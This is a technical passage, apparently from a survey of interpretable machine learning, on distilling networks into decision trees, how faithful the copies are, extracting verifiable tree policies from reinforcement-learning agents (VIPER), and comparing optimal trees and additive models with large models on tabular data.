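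Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, changed the tree itself so that it could be trained like a network. Each test in their soft tree multiplies every input feature by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability of taking the right branch. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. Because the branch probabilities change smoothly with the weights, gradient descent (the method of small steps that trains networks) can adjust the whole tree at once, whereas CART chooses tests one at a time. Training penalises the difference between each leaf's class probabilities and the target, weighted by the probability of reaching that leaf. An extra penalty discourages tests that send nearly everything the same way. To make a prediction, the tree uses only the leaf that the input is most likely to reach.

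Both groups used MNIST, which contains 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and Connect-4, where the task is to predict the winner from a board position. Frosst and Hinton also used Letter, which describes printed capital letters by numerical measurements.

| Data | Type of tree | Depth | Trained on true labels | Trained with a teacher | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 8 | 80.1% | 81.3% | 99.3% |
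| MNIST | Soft | 8 | 94.5% | 96.8% | 99.2% |
| Connect-4 | Ordinary | 8 | 67.5% | 70.7% | 86.6% |
| Connect-4 | Soft | 8 | 78.6% | 80.6% | not reported |
| Letter | Soft | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

Distillation raised accuracy every time, but only by one to three points. It gives a tree more information about what to compute without changing what the tree is able to compute. On MNIST, switching from ordinary tests to soft ones raised accuracy by 14 points without any teacher. As with the diagonal boundary, one test that combines features can replace many single-feature tests.

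The Connect-4 result for ordinary trees is weaker than it looks, because a model that always predicts a first-player win scores 65.8%. The distilled tree reached only 73.4%, even at depth 10 with room for 1,024 leaves.

Neither paper reports fidelity, but we can calculate a narrow range for it on MNIST. The teachers are wrong on less than 1% of images, so fidelity must be close to the student's accuracy. It is between 96.0% and 97.6% for the soft tree. The best depth-limited ordinary tree, which has depth 10 and an accuracy of 86.6%, has a fidelity between 85.8% and 87.3%, so it disagrees with its teacher on about one image in seven.

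The soft tree is more accurate but harder to read. Each test on MNIST has 784 weights. One image passes through eight tests, with 6,272 weights in total, and the whole tree has about 200,000. Frosst and Hinton display each set of weights as a picture. At one node where only "3" and "8" remain likely, the picture shows two areas that would join the ends of a 3 to make an 8, so a reader can see what the test does. In Connect-4, the top test separates games played near the edges from games played in the centre. The pictures are readable because pixels and board squares have positions. For tables of medical or financial data, each test would be a weighted sum of every column, much like a neuron.

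A soft tree is close to being a network. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), which uses such trees as surrogates for single predictions, cites a proof that any ordinary tree with *K* leaves can be rewritten as a network with two hidden layers. Neurons in the first layer carry out the *K* − 1 tests, and the second layer identifies the leaf that the results lead to. So a small network can always copy a small tree exactly, but parity shows that some small networks can't be copied exactly by a small tree.

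### Putting a tree on top of the network

Decision trees do badly on photographs, where single pixels mean very little. *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) therefore keeps the network and changes only its last step. The final layer of an image classifier holds one list of weights per class. The network computes features from the image and picks the class whose list matches them best. Wan's group clustered these lists, pairing the most similar classes first, until all the classes were joined in one tree. Each branching point gets the average of the lists below it.

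The resulting neural-backed tree compares the image's features with the averages on each side of a split, converts the matches into probabilities, and multiplies the probabilities along every path. It predicts the class with the highest product and can then print the path to that class, such as "animal, chordate, carnivore, cat".

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the tree scored 76.6% and the network it came from scored 77.2%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a tree built on a small network scored 77.1%, compared with 75.9% for the network itself. A conventional decision tree grown on the same network's features scored 64.5%.

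These scores depend on additional training that rewards correct decisions at the branching points. Without it, the CIFAR-100 tree scored 61.9%. So the original network's decisions did not fit the hierarchy well, and the printed sequence describes a network that Wan's group had retrained to fit it. This is fine if the retrained network will replace the original, but it doesn't much help a hospital understand the network it already uses.

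The retraining also makes it less clear that the tree loses no accuracy. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the smaller network scored 64.1% before retraining and the tree scored 64.2%. But the retrained network scored 66.6% with its ordinary last layer, over two points more than the tree. On CIFAR-100, the tree and the retrained network were about equal.

The hybrid leaves most of the computation unexplained. It judges that a photograph shows an animal because the features from all the earlier layers match one average better than another, but the tree does not show what those features are or how the network computed them. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to gain insight when the intermediate decisions are themselves a network's predictions.

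Even the name "animal" is a guess, because Wan's group named each branching point after training, by looking up the most specific noun that covers all the classes below it. To check the names, they tested a tree trained on ten classes with images from classes it had never seen. The "animal or vehicle" decision was right for 74.8% of images from 71 new classes, and the "carnivore or ungulate" (hoofed animal) decision for 67.8% of images from 19. The names are better than arbitrary, but these decisions must also depend a good deal on something else, such as background, shape or colour. On ImageNet, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues could find names for only some of the branching points (*Making decision trees accurate again*, 2020).

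The printed path can mislead too. Suppose the top decision gives vehicles 55% and animals 45%. If four vehicles split the 55% equally, each gets about 14%. If "cat" gets 90% of the animal share, it ends up with about 40% and becomes the prediction, even though vehicles were more likely at the top. Being able to recover from an early mistake helps accuracy, but the path to "cat" doesn't explain the prediction unless the reader also knows how the vehicle share was divided.

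### Smaller networks as students

Most distillation produces a smaller network, because engineers want models that run faster or fit on a phone. These smaller networks may be no easier to understand than the originals, since they can still have perhaps hundreds of thousands of weights, but they are useful for testing how well copying works. If one network can't copy another faithfully, we shouldn't assume that a tree has copied a network faithfully just because it predicts well.

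Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, tested the easiest case, in which teacher and student have the same design. With a small network for handwritten digits and plenty of examples, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images. With ResNet-56, a 56-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80%, even after they added 50,000 synthetic images to the training data. When the teacher was a group of five such networks, the best of many training recipes reached 86% agreement.

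Some of that agreement does not come from copying. Stanton's group also compared the original teacher with students trained on a different one. Those students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did, because models that are usually right will usually agree. A tree's fidelity figure needs a similar check. If a tree trained on the true labels agrees with the network almost as often as the distilled tree does, the distilled tree's fidelity is weak evidence that it has captured anything specific to that network.

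The student was large enough to copy its teacher exactly, so size can't explain the failures. Stanton and colleagues found similar results with another network design, on ImageNet and on film reviews. More varied training data helped a little, but the student failed mainly because training didn't find the exact copy. With a smaller network, ResNet-20, the student matched its teacher on only 79% of the images it was trained on, and about seventeen times as much training raised this to 83%.

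They then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's own. With 25% or less of the teacher in the mixture, the student still settled on a poor copy. With 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. A faithful copy therefore existed, but gradient descent found it only from nearby. Someone who trains a smaller network or a tree can't use this trick, because the teacher's weights don't fit the student. (CART doesn't use gradient descent, but it can miss good trees too.)

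Poor copying went unnoticed for years partly because it often doesn't reduce accuracy. A ResNet-56 trained to copy another ResNet-56 was more accurate than its teacher, and the extra data that raised the student's fidelity to the teacher lowered its accuracy. When the teacher was a group of networks, fidelity and accuracy rose together, though the most faithful student was not always the most accurate. Zhi-Hua Zhou had already pointed out this conflict between fidelity and accuracy for rules extracted from networks.

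Later studies disagree about how closely fidelity and accuracy are related. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) examined students with the same design as their teachers, including some trained on only part of the data. Fidelity always fell short of 100%, but the students that gained most from distillation tended to agree most with their teachers. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between fidelity and performance in language models.

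*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* counted matching answers, while the language-model study compared the wording and meaning of the teacher's and student's responses, including their reasoning on mathematical problems. Distillation made the students' text more like the teacher's than ordinary fine-tuning did, but students whose text was closer to the teacher's did not reliably perform better. A student could reach the right answer by different steps or describe the same steps in different words, and text similarity can't fully distinguish these cases. In either case, it would be risky to read a small model's reasoning as an account of how its teacher reasons.

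A readable tree is even less likely to be able to stand in for a whole language model, because it needs a fixed list of features and a manageable set of answers. It might copy the model's decisions on one narrow question, such as whether a customer's message is a complaint, if someone first defined suitable features of the message. Even if the tree had high fidelity on that question, we would learn nothing from it about how the model writes a reply.

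### Different trees from the same teacher

Even if a tree passes all these checks and agrees with its teacher on 95% of cases, repeating the procedure with a new random set of artificial examples may produce an equally faithful tree with different tests. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, studied how often this happens. Their teachers were random forests (groups of trees that vote) rather than networks, but most of their method works for any teacher.

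Trees are unstable because two tests often score almost equally well. If random variation puts a different feature at the top, everything below it changes. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep generating examples at each node until a repeat would probably choose the same test. For two competing tests, the number needed is roughly

*n* = 2*z*²σ²/Δ²,

where Δ is the gap between their Gini scores, σ is how much the gap varies from one example to the next, and *z* depends on the acceptable risk of a different choice (1.28 for a risk of 10%). With σ = 0.3 and a gap of 0.01, about 3,000 examples are enough. If the gap is 0.001, it takes about 300,000.

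A simulation with five features copied one forest 100 times at each of three limits: 10,000, 100,000 and a million examples per test. Agreement with the forest averaged about 95%, and raising the limit made no significant difference. But all 100 runs produced the same tree only with a million examples, so measuring fidelity did not reveal the instability at the lower limits. Real data could easily produce less stable trees, since the simulated data were almost tree-shaped. TREPAN's minimum of 1,000 examples per test looks small by comparison.

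Zhou's group also used data on 836 people who had answered an 88-question survey for severe depression. A tree that needs at most five answers from each person agreed with the forest about 90% of the time. The group created artificial patients by adding small random changes to real records, which preserves most of the correlations that TREPAN loses. With up to 500,000 artificial patients per test, 86 of 100 runs gave the same tree.

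Lu and Lee (2022), in *Distillation Decision Tree*, also studied the thresholds. They prove that if a feature has a single best threshold, the chosen threshold approaches it as the number of examples, *n*, grows. For a feature that ranges from *a* to *b*, they give an approximate 95% interval of ±3(*b* − *a*)/(2*n*), which is about five weeks either way for ages between 20 and 90 and 1,000 examples. The threshold at the top of a tree is therefore easy to estimate precisely if one is clearly best. If several are equally good, the choice keeps switching between them however many examples there are. Small errors also accumulate further down the tree, because each threshold determines which cases reach the next test.

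In *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, Lu and Lee (2025) repeat each split about 100 times and keep the most common result. Doing this for a large tree takes too much computing, so they do it only for the few tests near the top that people will read, and let an ordinary program grow big subtrees underneath for accuracy. They present this hybrid as both simple and predictive, but only the readable part is simple, and the predictions depend on the whole tree. A patient's prediction comes from a leaf deep in one of the subtrees, and the readable tests explain only how the patient got to that subtree. Lu and Lee also calculate how much of the tree's sorting each readable test accounts for, so a reader can see how much those tests leave out.

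How much instability matters depends on what the tree is for. Zhou and colleagues point out that if the tree itself makes the decisions, it explains them correctly even if chance determined some of its tests. A clinic that adopts the five-question survey can tell patients exactly how it reached a result. But if the clinic keeps the forest and uses the tree to explain it, a test that appears in one run and not in the next is weak evidence about the forest. The 86 matching runs all copied the same forest, so they don't show how much the tree would change if the forest were retrained on different patients, and Zhou's group did not measure this.

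## Turning a learned control policy into a tree

When a tree balances a pole or switches power lines, its answer to one case affects which case comes next, unlike in the copying experiments above. Such a tree is a policy, a rule that selects the action an agent (the program or robot that acts) takes in each state. The teacher is usually a network trained by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and training adjusts the network to increase the total reward.

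### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Suppose a network keeps a pole upright on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right at each step. Because the network does this well, the pole is nearly vertical in almost every state it visits, and a tree trained on those states gets few examples of a leaning pole. After one wrong push, the pole leans into a state the tree has no examples for, which makes a second mistake more likely. Even if the risk of a mistake stayed at 1% per step, the tree would have only a 13% chance of getting through 200 steps without one.

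Training the student on the states the teacher reaches is called behaviour cloning. DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, instead runs the student, records the states it reaches, and labels each with the action the teacher would take there. TREPAN also used the teacher to label extra cases, but it generated those cases artificially. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues compared behaviour cloning with DAgger on classic control problems and simulated robots, and DAgger produced better students on both kinds of task.

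DAgger still treats all mistakes alike. A wrong push hardly matters when the pole is vertical, but it can end the run when the pole is about to fall.

### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added weights to DAgger and called the result VIPER. Let *V*(*s*) be the total reward the teacher can expect from state *s* onwards, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) the total if the agent first takes action *a* and then follows the teacher. The weight of a state is what the worst action would lose:

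*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*).

If the teacher expects 150 in two states, and the worst push would leave 149 in one and 5 in the other, their weights are 1 and 145. VIPER then works as follows:

1. Run the teacher for several episodes and record each state with the teacher's action.
2. Draw a training set from the record, picking states with probability proportional to their weight.
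3. Fit a tree to it with CART.
4. Run the tree, label the states it reaches with the teacher's actions, add them to the record, and return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performed best.

When a teacher outputs only a probability for each action, VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability in place of *Q*. The weights then depend on how low a probability the teacher gives an action, which may not match how much reward that action would lose.

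### More matching actions, less reward

Bastani's group use a small example to show why counting matches can mislead. In one version, an agent has 30 steps and starts in cell 0 of a corridor that runs from cell −9 to cell 9. A way down from cell −8 leads to a reward of 30. Cell 9 has a slightly smaller reward, say 29.5, and cell −9 has none. The teacher walks left to cell −8 and goes down. Suppose the student is so simple that it can only go left all the time or right all the time.

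| Student | Moves that match the teacher's choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| Always right | 1 of 10 | 29.5 |

"Always left" makes one mistake, at cell −8, and loses everything. "Always right" disagrees with the teacher in every cell but the last, but almost none of these moves loses any reward, because the agent still has time to turn round and collect the 30. It loses 0.5 when it steps into cell 9. Bastani and colleagues prove that these step-by-step losses always add up to the gap in total reward between student and teacher.

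VIPER's weighting would not favor the better student here, however. In the corridor, trying to go down where there is no way down ends the episode with no reward. The worst action therefore loses 30 in every cell from −8 to 8, so all these cells get the same weight and "always left" still looks better. The proof concerns the loss from the action the student takes, while VIPER weights each state by the loss from the worst action available. The two measures agree when there are only two actions, as in the pole task, because the worst action is then the only possible mistake. The guarantee that Bastani's group prove for the weighted method also requires a kind of loss function that trees don't have, so VIPER has to be judged by its results.

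### What the trees achieved, and what was proved

| Task | Nodes in tree | Reward | Property checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 of 21 | How far the inputs can change before the action does, at five states |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 of 250 | The paddle never misses the ball |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 of 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps |

The trees received symbolic inputs, such as the position and speed of the ball and the paddle, whereas the Atari teacher worked from screen images. A proof about the Atari tree doesn't cover the program that extracts positions from those images. Bastani and colleagues consider using symbolic inputs reasonable, since most proofs need a symbolic description of the system anyway.

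The three proofs differ a lot in strength. For Atari Pong, Bastani's group had no equations for how the game moves, so they couldn't prove anything about winning. Instead, they measured robustness, the smallest change to a state that alters the chosen action. Each leaf of a tree covers a box of states, so robustness is the distance to the nearest box with a different action. Computing it took under three seconds per state. For a network playing the same game, a standard checking program needed between 12 and 649 seconds on four of five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

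Toy Pong replaces the opponent with a wall, and its equations are known. Within the box of states that each leaf covers, the tree always picks the same action and the ball and paddle move in straight lines, so "the paddle misses the ball" can be written as a long combination of linear inequalities. A solver either finds values that satisfy them, which give a counterexample, or proves that none exist. Checking 40 steps is enough, because by then any ball that started in the upper half of the screen must have come back up or been missed.

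The solver found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The tree had a perfect average over 50 games, so ordinary testing had not revealed this. Bastani's group found two repairs, and the solver confirmed that each one removes every counterexample:

- They added a test at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in the states that caused the trouble.
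- They lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9.

Lengthening the paddle changes the game, not the policy, which is reasonable when the engineers also design the machine. The original network did not fail on this counterexample, though it may have others that nobody can find. Editing leaves is also practical outside games. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024) describes a tree that controls heating and cooling, and a program that checks whether each leaf's action is in the right direction to correct an uncomfortable temperature. The researchers changed the leaves that failed this check.

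The cart-pole proof is the weakest of the three because it covers only ten of the 200 steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. In a second experiment, Bastani's group checked for stability, meaning that the system returns to rest after a small push. Both the network and its tree had perfect reward, but neither was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. To get a provably stable tree, the group had to use a different teacher, taken from control theory.

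*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) extended the cart-pole check to more steps, using trees trained directly by reinforcement learning. None of the trees with near-maximal reward was proven safe for all 200 steps, and one was proven safe for only 27. Some of the failures may be false alarms, because the checker encloses the reachable states in boxes that are slightly too large. Restarting training from the states that led to failures raised the average number of proven steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7.

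There is also some doubt about how much VIPER's weights help. On Atari Pong, DAgger, which doesn't use these weights, needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score, ten times as many as VIPER. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found no such difference on the same game. They suggest this may be because their trees use richer tests, because they limited the number of leaves rather than the depth, or because their teachers' *Q* values were poor.

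### Checkable by machine, readable by people

A solver can handle far more leaves than a person can. The trees that *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) prepares for verification have about 1,800 tests per agent at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20. Listing the features that appear most often in these tests doesn't show what an agent will do, though the paper calls them an interpretable audit trail.

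Kohler and colleagues objected in 2024 that VIPER's trees have "too many decision rules to be considered interpretable". The Pong tree has 769 nodes, 385 of them leaves, so the objection seems right if the aim is to understand the whole policy. It doesn't affect the proofs, though, and Bastani's group was aiming for verification. In a 2025 paper, Kohler and colleagues measure Lipton's two kinds of simulatability separately, one by the time a computer takes to choose a single action and the other by the size of the whole policy written as a plain program. They also reject the argument that trees must be easier to understand because they are faster to verify, since the programs that check trees and networks are very different.

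Kohler's group built smaller trees that can also test the difference between two features, such as the height of the ball minus the height of the paddle. With 64 nodes, these trees matched or beat the network on six of eight Atari games. Trees limited to single features did not come close at the sizes the group tried, because such trees need many leaves to follow a diagonal boundary. Even the trees that could compare features failed to control two simulated walking robots.

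### Finding the best small tree directly

If the tree has to be small, copying the teacher may be the wrong way to train it. The teacher's action is best only for an agent that will keep acting like the teacher. In the corridor, going left from cell 0 is a good start for an agent that will turn down at cell −8. A student that can't make that turn should go right, which the teacher never does from cell 0.

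Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, therefore do without a teacher. A Markov decision process is a full description of a task, with its states, actions, rewards and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Their program uses a variable *x*(*s*, *a*) for how often the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, with later steps counting for less, and maximises

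Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) × reward(*s*, *a*).

One set of constraints requires the agent to leave each state as often as it enters. Another sets *x*(*s*, *a*) to zero unless the leaf that covers *s* chooses *a*. The solver chooses all the tests and leaves together. If it finishes, it proves that no tree of that depth does better.

Vos and Verwer tried this on 13 small tasks with at most seven tests per tree. In eight of them, the tree performed nearly as well as the best policy of any size. The table compares some of their results with VIPER's at the same depth, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1.

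| Task | VIPER | Direct optimisation, two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation in three dimensions | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| XOR | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.80 | 0.43 |

In the frozen lake task, the agent slips as it crosses a grid with holes in it. VIPER's tree used leaves on the right-hand side of the grid, which the teacher often visits but the tree rarely reaches, and had too few left to avoid the holes on the other side. The XOR result is probably also due to CART's difficulty with features that matter only in combination.

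Direct optimisation needs a full description of the task, whereas VIPER needs only a simulator and a teacher. Direct optimisation can also be slow. The solver proved its tree optimal within two hours in seven of the 13 tasks, but on tic-tac-toe, which has 2,424 states, its tree still performed much worse than VIPER's at the time limit.

A task can also have several optimal policies, some much simpler than others. In an example from *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025), one optimal policy fits in a tree of depth 2, but the optimal policy that a standard tool computes doesn't fit even in depth 5. Someone who converted the tool's policy into a tree would wrongly conclude that the task needs a big tree.

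### When one action dominates

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) built a decision tree to imitate a network that relieves overloaded lines in a simulated grid with 14 substations. The network chooses among 219 ways of switching connections. The tree has depth 18 and 100 leaves. On test states where at least one line was above 85% of its limit, the tree chose the network's top action 78.3% of the time and one of its top three actions 99.9% of the time.

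These figures are less impressive than they look, because a single leaf holds 89.6% of the samples and always prescribes action 147, which rearranges substation 8. If test states are spread over the leaves in the same way, the other 99 leaves account for at most 10.4 percentage points of the agreement. Always taking action 147 would then match the network's top action at least 67.9% of the time, and one of its top three at least 89.5% of the time.

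Agreement with the network also predicted performance badly. In 100 simulated periods of three weeks, the network kept the grid running to the end 37 times and the tree 59 times. A random forest trained on the same data matched the network's top action in only 63.3% of test states, but it lasted to the end as often as the tree. Their total running times differed by two steps out of about 472,800. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the tree and forest did better than the network partly because the network was not fully trained and still chose its actions partly at random. They compared the tree with an agent that does nothing, which lasted to the end three times, but not with one that always takes action 147, so it is unclear how much the tree's other leaves matter.

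The tree is promising as a replacement for the network, though it briefly pushed one line above 120% of its limit and nobody has formally verified it. It would be misleading as a surrogate for explaining the network, because the network relies mainly on how heavily the lines are loaded, while the tree relies mainly on how the substations are connected. An engineer who read the tree would therefore get the network's reasons wrong, even where the actions match.

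### Pruning a policy tree

A large policy tree can also be pruned after training. CART prunes by counting errors on stored examples, but a policy is better tested by running the pruned tree and measuring its reward. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start from tree copies with up to 1,024 leaves. Their method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least visited ones, runs the tree again, and undoes the cut if the reward has dropped too far. Undoing cuts is necessary because some rarely visited nodes are crucial, perhaps because they handle the moments just before a fall. On most tasks this method worked better than cutting the tree at a fixed depth or removing tests that separate the actions only slightly.

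On a task that involves landing a spacecraft, the reward did not fall steadily:

| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

The good result for the tree with 32 leaves may be partly luck, because the rewards have standard deviations of roughly 90 to 165 and the tree with 31 leaves averaged only 168.2. Anyone who chooses a tree based on such a result should test it again on fresh runs. Ringer and Tokic accept that the number of leaves is only a proxy, and they did not test whether people understood the smaller trees better.

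The most drastic pruning comes from Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*. They trained a soft tree of depth 11 directly on a simulated maintenance problem, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. After pruning, one test and two leaves remained. The average lifetime cost was 1,594 units, compared with 1,541 for a neural network. With *s*1 as the share of the girders in the best of four conditions and *s*2 as the share in the second best, the policy is to repair the bridge in any year when

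5.72 *s*1 − 0.663 *s*2 − 3.88 ≤ 0,

and otherwise to do only routine maintenance. Because the policy is so short, engineers can add to it by hand. Adding a rule that requires major rehabilitation when more than 10% of the girders are in the worst condition lowered the average cost slightly, from 1,591 to 1,561 in a new set of simulations.

Even this policy is easy to misread. Maintenance is enough only when *s*1 is above a threshold between 68% and 71%, depending on *s*2. Moayyedi and Yang explain that maintenance may be enough if *s*1 is larger than *s*2, but for a bridge with 60% of its girders in the best condition and 40% in the second best, the left side comes to −0.71, so the policy calls for repair.

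## Simple models trained directly on the data

Like the bridge policy, most of the simple models that people use for prediction have no teacher, because analysts usually fit them to the true labels. Published estimates of how much accuracy a small model loses compared with the best large one range from nothing to almost twenty percentage points. These estimates depend on the kind of data, which datasets the researchers picked, how thoroughly they tuned each model, and how large they let the simple one grow.

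### How greedy tree building goes wrong

CART is greedy, meaning that it picks the split that looks best at each step and never revisits it. Suppose a disease shows up only in blood test A in adults and only in blood test B in children. Half of the patients are adults, half are positive on A, half are positive on B, and the three are independent. A doctor would ask about age first, but CART wouldn't, because half of the adults and half of the children are ill, so splitting by age leaves the Gini impurity at 1/2. Splitting by test A gives one group that is three-quarters ill and one that is three-quarters healthy, which lowers the impurity to 3/8. CART therefore starts with A or B, which does equally well.

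The table scores the resulting trees by error rate + α × number of leaves, with α = 0.02.

| Tree | Leaves | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age first, then the right blood test | 4 | 0% | 0.08 |
| CART, at most two tests per patient, pruned | 2 | 25% | 0.29 |
| CART, no depth limit | 6 | 0% | 0.12 |

CART uses this formula only to prune a tree it has already grown. GOSDT, which Lin and colleagues published in 2020, uses it to choose the whole tree. It can skip most of the possible trees because the best subtree for adults doesn't depend on the best subtree for children, so it solves the two separately. It also stores its answers for reuse, since "adults who are positive on A" is the same group whichever test came first. The penalty for each leaf also rules out many splits. If the errors in a group amount to only 1% of all patients, splitting the group adds at least 0.02 in penalty and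 reduces the error by at most 0.01.

Even so, the work can grow with the number of features raised to the power of the tree's depth. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) presents SPLIT, a program that searches exhaustively only near the top of the tree. It chooses the top tests as if all later splits would be greedy, then replaces the greedy parts with optimal subtrees. For trees of depth 5 with a full search of the top two levels, the work grows with the cube of the number of features instead of the fifth power. On records of bicycle rentals in Washington, GOSDT took roughly 1,000 seconds and SPLIT about 10. A variant that looks only one test ahead at a time took about one second. That variant would solve the blood-test problem, because once it tries age first, greedy splitting finds the rest.

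Babbar and colleagues chose this design after listing near-optimal trees for six datasets. Tests near the bottom of those trees were generally more likely than those near the top to match a greedy method's choices. The researchers also prove that for any depth limit there are data on which SPLIT is almost perfect and greedy splitting is little better than a coin toss. The proof doesn't show how common such data are.

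### What optimal trees gain on real data

van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, compared the two approaches on 109 public datasets. Each had a yes-or-no outcome, between 250 and 100,000 rows and at most 50 features. They tuned the size of both kinds of tree by cross-validation, which means repeatedly holding back part of the training data as a test. At depths 3, 4 and 5, the optimal trees were more accurate by 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 percentage points on average. Without a depth limit, CART came out marginally ahead of the optimal trees of depth 5, but its trees were five times larger. The blood-test example shows the same pattern: greedy splitting loses accuracy if the tree must stay small, and loses compactness if it needn't.

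This explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. In 2017 Bertsimas and Dunn held CART to the same depth as their optimal trees and reported a gain of one to two points over CART. In 2021 Zharmagambetov and colleagues let CART grow to depth 30 and compared it with GOSDT trees that averaged at most 3.4 leaves on any dataset, and CART often did better. The first comparison is more relevant to someone who wants a readable tree.

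Van der Linden and colleagues found that optimal trees kept their advantage over greedy trees as data increased, although some researchers had expected it to disappear. On one large dataset, with 10,000 training examples, an optimal tree with eight leaves roughly matched a CART tree with over a hundred. Optimal trees are also often thought to fit the quirks of their training data. On small samples they did so when their size was not tuned, but with tuning they were less prone to it than CART.

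Upadhya and Cohen report a much worse result for SPLIT. On 26 datasets, with 50 tuning trials per method and depth and a 15-minute training limit, CART averaged 85.2% and SPLIT 80.3%. A poor search can't fully explain this, since Babbar and colleagues prove that SPLIT never scores worse than greedy splitting on the training data if both use the same yes-or-no features and the same limits. But SPLIT, unlike CART, has to turn every number into yes-or-no features, so SPLIT may have lost useful thresholds. It may also have run out of time on the larger tables. Van der Linden's group gave both methods the same yes-or-no features, and got similar results on some of the datasets with an optimal method that handles raw numbers.

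In Upadhya and Cohen's comparison, the best method using ordinary single-threshold tests reached 86.2%. Their own trees, whose nodes apply a curve to a feature and can have three branches, reached 88.0%. As with soft trees, using richer tests improved results more than searching better for ordinary ones.

### Additive models

Additive models, with their separate curve for each feature, are usually called generalized additive models, or GAMs. Such a model computes a score:

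score = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ).

A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up the contributions of the features, each given by its own curve, and converts the total score into a probability. A reader can plot each curve to see what that feature contributes. In Rudin's example of using age to help predict crime, a linear model must change the score by the same amount for each extra year, whereas a GAM can let the risk fall with age and then level off.

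GAMs and trees fail on different problems. A GAM can represent "*x*2 is larger than *x*1" with two straight lines, while a tree needs 50 leaves to get the error down to 1%. But in the blood-test problem, a GAM can correctly classify at most seven of the eight combinations of age group and test results, because the meaning of each test depends on age and separate curves can't express that. Analysts can add terms for pairs of features and draw them as heat maps, though the reader then has more plots to study.

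### Tables on which simple models keep up

Rudin and colleagues compared models on credit records that FICO, an American credit-scoring company, released for a 2018 competition. The task is to predict from 23 features whether someone will default on a loan. The first five figures below are averages over ten test sets, and the sixth is a cross-validation average.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
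| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% |
| Sparse GAM with 11 features | 72.4% |
| GOSDT tree with 7 leaves | about 72% |

(Boosted trees are long sequences of small trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it.) Most of the averages have an uncertainty of about two points, so their order means little. The seven-leaf tree is not measurably less accurate than the neural network, and GOSDT found it in 8.1 seconds. The competition's organizers had asked for explanations of black-box models because they assumed that no readable model would be accurate enough.

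Rudin had a similar experience when predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' notes and electrical records, some dating from the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Engineers could also read the logistic regression models, and their comments helped Rudin's team correct the data and refine the problem. This made the predictions more accurate, an improvement that a benchmark with fixed data can't measure.

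### Tables on which large models lead

To compare 16 kinds of model at their best, *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tried about 200 settings for most of them and combined the best into ensembles. It used 51 of the 1,053 datasets it examined from earlier benchmarks, each with a real prediction task and between 500 and 250,000 training rows. Boosted trees were still strong, but the best neural networks matched or beat them after tuning and combining. Tabular foundation models led on smaller tables. These networks train in advance on many other tables and then read a new table's training rows as input, so they need no tuning for it. Newer ones, such as *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), have appeared since, so the order at the top may have changed.

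This is good evidence that large models predict better on many tables, but it doesn't show how much better they are than a readable model. The 16 methods include linear models and one kind of GAM, but no single decision tree. The main ranking also uses Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means an expected win in 91% of comparisons. A model that wins every comparison by a tenth of a percentage point gets the same rating as one that wins by ten points. A hospital considering a seven-leaf tree needs to know how much less accurate it would be.

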